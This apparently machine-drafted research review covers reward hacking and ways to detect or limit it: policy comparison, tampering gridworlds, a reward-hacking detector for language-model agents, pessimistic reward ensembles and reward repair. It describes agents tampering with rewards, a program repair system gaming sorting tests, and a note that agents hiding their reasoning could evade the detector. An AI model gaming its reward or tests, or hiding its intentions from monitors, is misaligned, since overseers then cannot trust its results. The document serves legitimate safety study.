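Finding faults in a reward by comparing policies is easier than getting the reward right at the start, because a person only has to object when they see bad behaviour, such as a robot driving across the grass. Training varied policies shows them more of the bad behaviour that the reward allows.

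### Two routes with nearly the same score

Suppose the customer watches the delivery robot use both routes and marks each one out of 100.

| Route | Proxy reward | Customer's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 100 | 20 |
| Pavement | 97 | 95 |

The proxy rewards differ by 3 points and the customer's marks by 75. The customer also ranks the routes in the opposite order to the proxy, which is the condition in Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability. Such a reversal shows that the proxy differs from what the customer wants, whatever marking scale the customer uses.

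If the two rankings agreed, a large gap in the marks would be harder to interpret. Suppose the customer had marked the lawn route 95 and the pavement route 20. Perhaps the customer had to leave for work, and the robot on the pavement arrived a few seconds too late. Those seconds would then matter far more than the proxy implies, but the fastest route would still be the best one. To rule out such explanations, the designer needs an upper limit, $L$, on how many marks one point of proxy reward could be worth. If $V(\pi)$ is the judge's mark for a policy, something other than the proxy must be affecting the marks when

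$$|V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)| > L\,|J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)|.$$

If $L$ is 2, a difference of 3 points in proxy reward explains at most 6 marks. Equal proxy rewards explain none, so the comparison is most informative for policies whose proxy rewards are nearly equal. Both proxy rewards should also be high. Ranking two clumsy robots wrongly does little harm, because training is unlikely to end with either of them.

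We can't tell from the gap alone what is missing from the reward. The lawn route may also pass the customer's bedroom window, and the low mark could be for the loss of privacy. A third policy that crosses the lawn out of sight of the window would help distinguish the two explanations. Ten policies need only ten marks but give 45 pairs to compare, so a varied set can narrow down the cause with fairly little marking. If the judge is a person, asking them the reason for the low mark takes even less effort.

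The conclusion also depends on the judge being right. A customer who wrongly believes that the robot's tyres ruin grass would give the lawn route the same low mark. The comparison shows that the judge's mark conflicts with the reward, but the designer still has to decide which is right.

### A small gap proves nothing

Suppose the customer instead gives the two routes marks of 94 and 95. The reward may be correct, the customer may have missed the damage to the grass, or both policies may exploit the same fault.

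For example, the robot's timer might stop as soon as the parcel passes the garden gate. Every fast policy may then learn to throw the parcel over the gate, whichever route it takes to get there. A customer who follows the robots on a map will give both routes a high mark, while one who opens the parcel and finds a broken vase will give both a low mark. In either case, comparing the routes doesn't reveal the fault, because their marks are the same. The second customer's low marks are still a warning, so it helps to look at the marks themselves as well as the differences between them.

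With a reliable judge, a large enough gap proves that the reward has a fault, but a small gap does not prove that the reward is sound, because all the policies may share the same fault. If they all throw the parcel, comparing a hundred of them provides no more evidence about throwing than comparing two. The test can detect a fault only if at least one high-scoring policy avoids it, which depends on how the designer trained the set.

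### Two small worlds in which cheating pays

*Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, tested whether varied populations keep honest policies when dishonest ones earn more reward. The experiments used two gridworlds from a set that DeepMind published for AI safety research. In each, an agent moves one square at a time on a small board, and a run lasts 100 moves.

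In *Rocks and Diamonds*, the agent can push three rocks and a diamond around the board. It earns 1 point for each time step the diamond is in a goal area and loses 1 point per step for each rock there. One switch on the board reverses the sign of the reward for rocks, so that they earn points, and another reverses it for the diamond, so that it loses points. If the agent flips the rock switch and pushes all four objects into the goal area, it earns 4 points per step.

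In *Tomato Watering*, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns 0.02 points per step for each plant that looks watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, all the plants look watered, even those that are dry. The easiest way to earn the maximum reward is to walk to that square and stay there.

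Nilsen also recorded a hidden safety score, which the algorithms never used. In this score, the diamond is worth +1 and each rock −1 regardless of the switches, and only plants that are actually watered count. With the rock switch flipped and everything in the goal area, the agent earns a reward of 4 per step but a hidden score of $1-3=-2$.

| | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
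| Highest possible reward | 300 | 54.19 |
| Hidden score for good intended behaviour | 93 | about 15 |
| Tampering compared with the intended task | harder | much easier |

Nilsen compared four algorithms that evolve small neural networks. NEAT selects networks for reward alone, and it protects variety in their structure but not in their behaviour. The others were novelty search, novelty search with local competition, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the highest-scoring policy in each cell of a grid of behaviours. Each algorithm ran ten times in each world, with a million evaluations per run. Nilsen repeated the tests for all but NEAT with a second behaviour descriptor.

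### Which algorithms kept an honest policy

NEAT did not keep a good honest policy in any run. In Rocks and Diamonds, the early populations included some fairly safe policies, but selection for reward replaced them despite the variety in network structure, and the best hidden score fell to about zero.

The first set of descriptors used knowledge of each task. For Rocks and Diamonds, the descriptor was the final positions of the diamond and the three rocks. With it, both quality diversity algorithms (MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition) kept a policy with the ideal hidden score of 93 in all ten runs. Novelty search also found the intended behaviour, though some runs lost it for a time.

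The descriptor worked without recording whether the agent had touched a switch, because tampering increases the reward only if it changes where the objects end up. A policy that cheats with the rock switch will usually leave rocks in the goal area, whereas the intended policy leaves only the diamond there. The two policies therefore rarely compete for the same place in the population. So a descriptor can protect the intended behaviour without measuring the exploit, as long as it measures something the exploit changes.

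For Tomato Watering, Nilsen's descriptor was the number of plants the agent watered and the number of different squares it visited. All three diversity algorithms kept some policies that tried to water the plants, but did not reliably reach the best hidden scores. Nilsen suggests that tampering was so easy that the search gained little by developing the skills that honest watering needs. The descriptor may also have contributed, because an agent that waters many plants and then goes to the bucket square could land in the same cell as an honest agent and earn a higher reward.

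Nilsen acknowledges that counting watered plants may be unrealistically helpful. The count comes close to measuring what the designer wants, and a designer who could measure that might simply put it in the reward.

The second set of descriptors used no knowledge of the tasks. For the two novelty search algorithms, the descriptor was the list of all 100 moves. That list is far too long for the MAP-Elites grid, so MAP-Elites used the number of moves in each of the four directions.

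In Rocks and Diamonds, novelty search then failed to find or keep good policies of any kind. The quality diversity algorithms did better and still had an ideal policy at the end of many runs. Nilsen found no statistically significant difference in their best hidden scores between the two descriptors. But ten runs per version is a small sample, and the best and average hidden scores both fell during the runs. Longer runs might have lost more of the honest policies.

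In Tomato Watering, the generic descriptors did significantly worse for all three algorithms. Under novelty search with local competition, every policy in the final population of every run tampered. The agents made different moves but ended up on the same square. A measure based on actions counted this as variety, as in Fu and colleagues' example of the idle football player.

This is an extreme case of the one-sidedness described above. Although the population was diverse by its own measure, any two policies a judge compared would both have been cheating. The judge might have noticed the dry plants, but comparing the policies would not have helped.

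### Finding an honest policy is not the same as finding the fault

Even the successful populations contained many policies that cheated. In Rocks and Diamonds, the average hidden score fell throughout the runs of both quality diversity algorithms, even though the best policy's hidden score stayed at 93. The policy that scored highest on the specified reward was one of the cheats, so a designer who selected by that reward would have deployed it.

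The Oslo group later demonstrated a simple way to choose a better policy. They ranked the policies in each final population by reward and went down the list until they reached one that did not cheat. They counted a policy as safe if its hidden score matched its reward in three test runs. In every population they searched, this method found a safe policy that performed well, and it took far fewer evaluations than starting a new search. The populations came from the two quality diversity algorithms with task-specific descriptors.

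The demonstration assumes that somebody has already discovered the cheat and can recognise it reliably. The researchers could do this because they had the hidden score. Their experiments therefore test whether honest policies survive, which is necessary for detecting the fault by comparison, but not whether anyone could work out from the policies alone that the reward was faulty.

A comparison could have revealed the fault. Suppose one policy pushes the diamond into the goal area and keeps it there for 80 steps, which earns a reward of 80. Another flips the rock switch and keeps one rock in the goal area for 80 steps, which also earns 80. Their hidden scores are 80 and −80. A judge who knows that the job is to collect diamonds would see the difference at once and could tell from the equal rewards that something was wrong with the reward process, even without knowing that the switches exist.

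However, both policies in the pair score far below the maximum reward of 300. A near-optimality threshold of 0.9 would remove every policy that scores less than 270, including the intended one. The designer would have to compare policies across the whole range of scores to find this pair.

### Surprises from evolutionary searches

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose algorithms produced something unexpected. One concerns the six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues trained to recover from damage. Their map of gaits had a cell for walking without any foot ever touching the ground, which they expected to stay empty. When MAP-Elites filled it, they watched a video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

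Lehman and colleagues class this gait as a legitimate solution, not an exploit. The robot moved fast without using its feet, as intended. The gait is still a useful example of what a diverse search can reveal, because the descriptor measured foot contact and the team had assumed that this covered every way of walking. Searching only for the fastest gait would have given them no particular reason to try that cell. If scraping the elbows damaged the motors, an engineer could compare this gait with an equally fast ordinary one and discover that the reward for speed leaves out wear.

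In another case from the collection, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites got round this restriction by finding movements that hit the box in just the right way to force the gripper open, so that the arm could hold the box again.

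Most of the faulty rewards in the collection were found without a deliberate search for variety. One researcher, for instance, evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Most good creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally the search produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. A person would judge these two high-scoring behaviours very differently, and together they show that the score rewarded height as well as jumping.

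The researcher then changed the score to the height reached by whichever part of the body had started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better. These were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

In this second case, the extraordinary score was enough to suggest a problem, and the researcher only had to watch the creatures to find it. Comparing policies is more useful when an exploit scores about as well as the intended behaviour, because the score then gives no reason to suspect a fault.

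In one anecdote, researchers gave GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty programs, a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A correct sorting program passes the same tests, but given 3, 1 and 2, it returns 1, 2, 3, while GenProg's version returns an empty list. Anyone who compares the two outputs will see which is wrong and that the tests never checked for missing numbers.

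### Training classifiers to disagree

Such a comparison requires an input on which the programs behave differently. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method, DivDis, for finding such inputs for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs such as photographs. DivDis trains several classifiers that fit the same labelled data but disagree on other data, then selects the inputs on which they disagree most for labelling.

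Lee and colleagues describe a set of labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two classifiers, one using the animal and the other using the ground, can both label every photograph correctly. Determining which classifier is intended requires more data, and one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough. Accuracy on the original photographs corresponds to the proxy reward, on which both classifiers score perfectly.

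The researchers define the set of acceptable classifiers as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f : \mathcal{L}(f)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the average error of classifier $f$ on data like the training set. This plays the same role as a near-optimality threshold. The method works as follows:

1. One neural network produces several sets of predictions through separate output layers, called heads. Each head learns to label the training data correctly.
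2. The heads also make predictions for unlabelled data from the conditions in which the classifier will work. Training penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads, which here measures how well one head's answers predict the other's. A further term stops a head from giving nearly every input the same label.
3. The method ranks the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$, and a person labels those at the top.
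4. The method keeps the head that gets the most of these labels right.

Minimising the mutual information between two heads is a better objective than maximising their disagreement. If one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, they disagree on every photograph, but both may be relying only on the ground. Each head's answers perfectly predict the other's, so the mutual information penalty is high and training pushes the second head towards a different feature.

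Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the hardest version, every waterbird in the training set had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. All the methods in the table used two classifiers.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
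| Ordinary ensemble of separately trained classifiers | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, choosing one member with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to comparing policies. Extra labels helped little when both members of an ordinary ensemble had the same weakness, and became valuable only after Lee and colleagues had trained the heads to differ. If a designer trains a few policies in the ordinary way and they behave alike, that similarity is therefore little reassurance about the reward.

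Similarly, a customer comparing two delivery robots should watch the runs in which they behave most differently. A delivery to a house without a lawn will not help, because both robots will probably take the same route. A few well-chosen runs may be enough. In a test on pairs of images joined side by side, DivDis needed only one label to find the better head. The researchers could also choose without a label by checking which half of the joined image each head relied on.

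DivDis could distinguish a classifier that used the background from one that used the bird because its unlabelled data included birds on the wrong background. If every bird in that data had been on its usual background, the two classifiers would have given the same answers. The designer of a reward may not have test cases that separate policies in this way. They need to test policies in situations where the missing consideration makes a difference, without knowing what it is.

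The results were also weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In a version where the misleading feature did not match the labels perfectly, a competing method reached 81.1 per cent on the worst group when the researchers tuned it using information about the groups, but only 40.6 per cent without that information. DivDis needed less knowledge about the fault than the tuned method, and reached 55.0 per cent.

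### Searching for varied failures in one policy

Designers can also keep the policy fixed and vary the test conditions. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a short list of different crashes is more informative than a long list of similar ones. They used quality diversity algorithms to search for starting conditions in which a trained policy fails in varied ways. The algorithms keep an archive of starting conditions, each with a descriptor of what the policy does there, and favour conditions in which the policy earns a low reward.

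The experiments used a simulated lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a taxi, with 5,000 tests per run and ten random seeds. The comparison methods were random testing and MDPFuzz, a tool designed to test policies. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing in all three environments, with an average improvement of 30 per cent for the walker, at most 12 per cent for the taxi and a much larger gain for the lander. Novelty search was less consistent, doing better than MAP-Elites on the walker but finding 23 per cent fewer failures than random testing on the taxi.

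The evidence that the failures were more varied is mixed. For the lander, both diversity algorithms found more than twice as many kinds of failure as random testing by the descriptor's count, but the lander's final states were less varied than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander first touched down in many different places, which the descriptor recorded, and then often crashed into the same edge of the landscape. In the other two environments, the number of kinds of failure did not differ significantly from random testing.

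The choice of descriptor mattered here too. Across four different descriptors for the walker, novelty search found anywhere from about 20 per cent fewer failures than random testing to 90 per cent more. MAP-Elites varied less and beat random testing with all four.

As it stands, this kind of testing does not reveal faults in the reward. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a failure, such as a crash or an illegal move, and searched for conditions with low rewards. A reward hack earns a high reward, so the search would tend to miss it. To look for hacks, a designer would have to search for conditions in which the reward is high but a judge's score is low, which could require a lot of judging.

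Mazouni and colleagues also describe *differential testing*, an existing technique that is closer to comparing policies. Testers give several neural networks the same input and look for cases where their decisions differ. As with the two sorting programs, they do not need to know the right answer beforehand. The two approaches could be combined, with one search for varied policies and another for conditions in which those policies behave differently. If snow protects the lawn from the robot's wheels, for instance, a customer who watches deliveries only in winter may see nothing wrong with either route.

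### Detecting hacks by language-model agents

Language models that act as agents can also earn a reward by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small neural network to recognise this. They used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of agents carrying out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The detector reads the record of one run, including the agent's written reasoning, and estimates whether the agent hacked the reward, without comparing policies.

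During training, the network compares records by turning each one into a point and learning to place two points close together if the runs match in whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its instructions told it to. A simple classifier then separates the hacks from the other runs. On 690 test records, the detector caught 83 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the runs without hacks. A large language model that read the same kind of record caught 71 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Belenky and colleagues estimate that their detector costs roughly one ten-thousandth as much per record.

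The detector relied heavily on the agents' reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the share of hacks caught fell to 9 per cent. A new detector trained without the reasoning caught 23 per cent, so an agent that hid its intentions could probably evade this method.

The test was also somewhat artificial. The agents hacked because their prompts encouraged them to, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to hacking. Messages from the honest runs were not rewritten, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise rewritten text.

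Comparing policies could provide evidence that does not depend on the agents' explanations. The cleaned collection contained 2,386 rewarded hacks and 3,516 rewarded honest runs. For tasks that have both, a judge could compare what the agents produced in two runs that earned the same reward, as with the two sorting programs. This could reveal a fault in a test that nobody had yet labelled as hackable. But it would need at least one honest solution for each faulty test, and a judge who could tell it from a hack.

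## The case for one cautious policy and a better reward

Most arguments for keeping several policies assume that somebody will examine the policies and choose well among them. A designer who doubts the reward could instead spend that effort improving it, and train a single policy to be careful wherever the reward might still be wrong. People who prefer this approach object to diverse training and have their own methods.

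### More ways to satisfy the wrong reward

A near-optimality threshold selects policies only by how well they do on the proxy reward. If the proxy is wrong, the policies that clear the threshold satisfy the wrong reward in different ways. Kumar and colleagues accept this in the statement of risks in their SMERL paper. Their algorithm learns several ways to optimise a reward, so how well that reward matches the task limits how robust and predictable its behaviour can be.

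SMERL could even train good behaviour out of a policy. Suppose again that the delivery robot's timer stops when the parcel passes the garden gate. Throwing the parcel scores 100 and handing it to the customer scores 85. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, a policy that hands parcels over falls below the threshold. SMERL then trains it on the proxy alone until it learns to throw, and the designer may end up with five policies that all throw parcels, in different ways.

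Advocates of diversity can reply that the intended behaviour sometimes scores nearly as well as the exploit, as the pavement route does at 97. A set of policies that keeps the intended behaviour is better than a single incautious policy, but opponents propose a single cautious one. The only cautious competitor in Kumar and colleagues' experiments was trained to withstand physical pushes, not errors in the reward.

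### A diversity bonus can be hacked too

A diversity bonus is itself a proxy. The designer wants useful variety and rewards something measurable, such as unusual wording. Hu and colleagues expected their language model to exploit the bonus in DIVER, because on a hard problem it is much easier to write something different than something correct. They took four precautions:

- They defined the bonus for each step as the change in diversity, a form that is meant to leave the best policies unchanged (though their derivation does not quite achieve this).
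- They capped the bonus.
- They reduced its weight as training went on.
- They gave it only to correct answers.

They tested the last precaution by removing it. When every answer could earn the bonus, or only wrong ones could, the model's answers became extremely long, because long answers could vary more. Its test scores also fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the answers from growing, but accuracy remained poor.

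GRPO's normalisation helps explain why the diversity bonus has such a large effect. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from them. But if one of them earns a bonus of 0.01, GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, giving that answer a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. A bonus of 1 would produce the same weights. Restricting the bonus to correct answers prevents this on questions that the model always gets wrong. When all eight answers are correct, the bonus alone still determines the weights, and scaling it down makes no difference.

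He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, describe a similar problem in training image generators, where a reward model may give very similar scores to all the images in a group. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which reduced reward hacking somewhat. Their diversity term multiplies an image's weight by its distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the image scores above the group's average, so that bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

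These precautions are a reasonable reply to the objection when the main reward is sound, as it was for Hu and colleagues, who could check whether a mathematical answer was right. If the main reward is faulty, an exploit scores highly and can earn the bonus as well, so restricting the bonus to high-scoring behaviour doesn't protect against the faults that a diverse set is supposed to guard against.

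### The cost of checking ten policies

Ten policies need not take ten times as much training as one. SMERL's policies share a network, and Zahavy and colleagues' team of ten chess players needed no more training games than a single AlphaZero. Checking the policies is a bigger problem. If each approved policy has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault that the safety review missed, the chance that at least one of ten is dangerous is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18 per cent. This matters most if the agent switches between policies by itself after deployment, as SMERL's agents do when conditions change. Kumar and colleagues leave open how many policies a task needs, so it is hard to plan the checking.

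Unpredictability can be a risk in itself. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, discuss AI systems that keep producing new things, such as scientific discoveries or new skills in a game. By the definition they use, such a system always goes on to produce some output that an observer will find harder to predict than the earlier ones, so nobody can check in advance that everything it produces will be safe. They add that outputs take more computing and human time to evaluate as they become more complex, and argue that such a system cannot be fast, novel and safe at once.

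Only part of this argument applies to a set of diverse policies. Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward gives people some idea of what the agent will do. SMERL and DOMiNO have a fixed reward and produce a fixed number of policies, which a reviewer can examine after training. Novelty search, which leaves progress towards the goal out of its score, is closer to the systems that worry Sheth and colleagues. Still, adding a diversity term makes the reward a less useful guide to behaviour. An engineer can expect a robot trained only for speed to take a fast route, but knows less about what a robot will do if it was trained to score at least 90 and differ from nine others.

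Advocates of diversity can reply that surprises are useful if they happen in simulation. Sheth and colleagues themselves mention research that uses MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that make language models misbehave, so that developers can train the models to resist them. A single policy may also behave unpredictably in untested conditions.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. A reward that works in those situations may omit something that matters elsewhere, so their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one rather than as its definition.

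The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on each kind of ground. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, and the intended weights $w$ are unknown. It works as follows:

1. Find out how an agent trained on the written reward behaves in the training environment, and record the average features of that behaviour, $\tilde\phi$.
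2. Score each candidate $w$ by how good this behaviour would be if $w$ were the intended reward:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

3. Draw a sample of candidates from this distribution.
4. In a new environment, choose the path $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable candidate:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

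$P(w)$ is the probability we assign to $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential score for every reward the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate under which all behaviour scored highly would look likely whatever the designer wrote.

Suppose the designer wrote the delivery robot's speed reward in a town with no lawns. Whether the intended reward adds 30 points for crossing a lawn, deducts 30 or ignores it, the robot would behave the same way there, so the method cannot distinguish these possibilities. When the robot meets a lawn, the route across it is worth 130, 70 or 100, and the pavement is worth 97. The average for crossing is 100, so a robot that maximised the expected reward would still cross. The worst case is 70, so the cautious robot takes the pavement.

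Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the harder tests, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, none of which labelled lava. The designer's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots inferred possible rewards from the sorted squares, which made it harder to find rewards that fitted the training behaviour and to tell how uncertain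 those rewards were.

A cautious policy also needs a baseline, because the worst case depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several choices. If the starting position is assigned zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. They got the best results by assigning zero to the average behaviour in training, so that an uncertain robot tries to act as it did in training.

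The researchers acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They also don't expect the method to work unless at least one of the candidate rewards reasonably approximates the intended one. If the robot described each kind of ground only by its colour, for instance, a weighted sum of colour values probably couldn't express "avoid lava".

A further weakness of the formula is that it assumes the written reward produced good behaviour in the training environment. If the lawn was already there and the robot crossed it, the method counts the crossing as evidence that the designer approved. It therefore protects against new situations, but not against a fault that already affected behaviour when the designer wrote the reward. A person who compared the lawn and pavement routes could still notice such a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up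 questions to the designer to be important, and varied policies could supply examples to ask about.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to be cautious is to keep the new policy close to one that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* justifies this by looking at how designers choose proxies. Average speed seems a good measure of traffic flow because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The paper therefore requires the proxy and the intended reward to have a positive correlation, $r$, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It assumes nothing about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, such as stopping on the slip road to keep other cars off the motorway.

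The correlation becomes a less reliable guide as the new policy moves away from the reference. *Correlated Proxies* measures the distance between their occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^{2}=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)^{2}}{\rho^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1.$$

Let $\tilde G$ be the new policy's improvement over the reference on the proxy, and $G$ its improvement on the intended reward. Each is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

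$$G\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^{2})\,\chi^{2}}\right).$$

To see why, we can split the proxy into a part that follows the intended reward and a remainder that is unrelated to it under the reference policy. A policy can gain from the remainder only by visiting states and actions in different proportions from the reference, and the square root is the most it can gain. Training therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for divergence, and this penalty can be smaller when the proxy is better.

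Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and the new policy spends all its time on things the reference policy does 1 per cent of the time. The divergence is 99, so the proxy score must improve by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any real improvement. If the reference policy does those things half the time, the divergence is 1 and an improvement of 0.44 standard deviations is enough.

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but theirs usually compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, using a measure called the KL divergence. In a physical task, this can miss much of the difference in behaviour. A robot that turns onto the lawn takes one unusual action and then drives straight ahead, as it would on the pavement. A penalty on actions applies to the turn, while a penalty on occupancy measures applies to all the time on the grass. *Correlated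 Proxies* estimates this second penalty by training a classifier to tell the two policies apart, and uses the estimate to keep one policy close to the other. *Diversity is All You Need* used a similar classifier to push policies apart.

They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language-model training. In each case, training on the proxy alone produced a policy that did worse than the reference on the intended reward. Penalising differences in occupancy measures prevented this and produced policies that did better than the reference. With a penalty on actions instead, it was hard in some tasks to find a setting that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement.

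Staying close can have serious drawbacks. He and colleagues trained an image generator to follow detailed instructions, such as how many objects to draw. The table compares the generator's training score with a separate model's estimate of how much people would like its images.

| Training | Instruction score | Estimated human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
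| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the loss of quality but also prevented much of the gain in following instructions. GARDO penalises only the roughly 10 per cent of images whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with scores from two other reward models. It also replaces the reference policy with the current policy from time to time, so the penalty does not hold back later progress.

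Advocates of diversity can point to the last two rows. Adding the diversity term improved the estimated preference without lowering the instruction score, and raised He and colleagues' measure of variety from 19.98 to 24.95, so diversity and caution can evidently work together. But GARDO's images still had a lower estimated preference than those of the original model, and the ordinary penalty did best on that measure. Updating the reference is also risky, because a policy that has begun to exploit the reward could become the new standard of good behaviour.

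The more basic reply is that a designer may have no policy worth staying close to. If the reference policy always crosses the lawn, a new robot kept close to it would make the same mistake.

### Pessimism across several reward models

When the reward comes from a trained model, designers can train several such models and distrust any behaviour that the models score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. As a language model trains against it, the answers tend to improve at first and then get worse as the language model exploits the reward model's errors.

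They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then combined the five scores $R_i$ in one of two pessimistic ways, taking either the lowest score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\mathrm{var}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(R_i-\bar R)^{2}.$$

Suppose four of the five models give an answer 4 points, and the fifth, which has a fault, gives it 20. A second answer gets 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. A plain average ranks the first answer higher, at 7.2 against 6. The first pessimistic rule compares the lowest scores, 4 and 5, and ranks the second answer higher. The other rule, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, also ranks the second answer higher, at 5.8 against about −13.

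Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and in some tests they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate human disagreement. In one experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of five reward models picked the one it scored highest. Using the ensemble improved final performance over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. A plain average of the five models' scores gave about the same gain, so much of the improvement came from having several models. With noisy labels, however, quality eventually started to fall under the plain average but not under the pessimistic rules.

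When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced the decline in quality but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance. The ensemble therefore still needed a penalty for moving away from the original policy, but a much smaller one.

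Coste and colleagues warn that taking the lowest score can be too conservative. It works best when some behaviour does fairly well under every reward, like policy C in the earlier example. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation (2024)* adds that ensembles take extra memory and computation. The cautious approach also needs these resources because it uses several models, even if it produces only one policy to check.

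Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also takes account of disagreement between the people who judge behaviour. The method gives less weight to a reward when either an ensemble's estimates or the judges' marks vary widely. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking than with competing methods. The largest reduction was in simple gridworlds, and the human judges were simulated. The method also relies on an assumption about the error in the reward, $\Delta$:

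$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[|\Delta(s,a)|\bigr]\le f\bigl(\sigma_m(s,a),\sigma_h(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the ensemble's estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the judges' marks, and $f$ increases with both. In other words, large errors occur only where the estimates or the judges disagree. If none of the judges knows that the customer minds about the grass, they may all approve of the lawn route, and the method has no reason to distrust it.

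As their main reply, advocates of diverse policies can argue that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimisation only if at least one reward model does not overrate the bad behaviour. ROSA has a similar requirement, since it can only prepare for rewards in its distribution. But the pessimistic rules tend to avoid behaviour that the models disagree about, whereas ROSA keeps it as an option for somebody to choose later. This difference favoured ROSA in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with eight judges, because no answer could satisfy all of them.

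### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Caution limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction, $g$, from human preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\mathrm{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The method needs a reference policy and repeats four steps:

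1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Pair its runs with runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Update the correction to fit all the answers so far, and start again.

The answers do not settle what the correction should be. If a person prefers the pavement run to the lawn run, the method could raise the reward for the pavement or lower it for the lawn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known reward hacks come from rewards that are too generous to bad behaviour, so their method prefers to lower the reward for the worse run. It minimises

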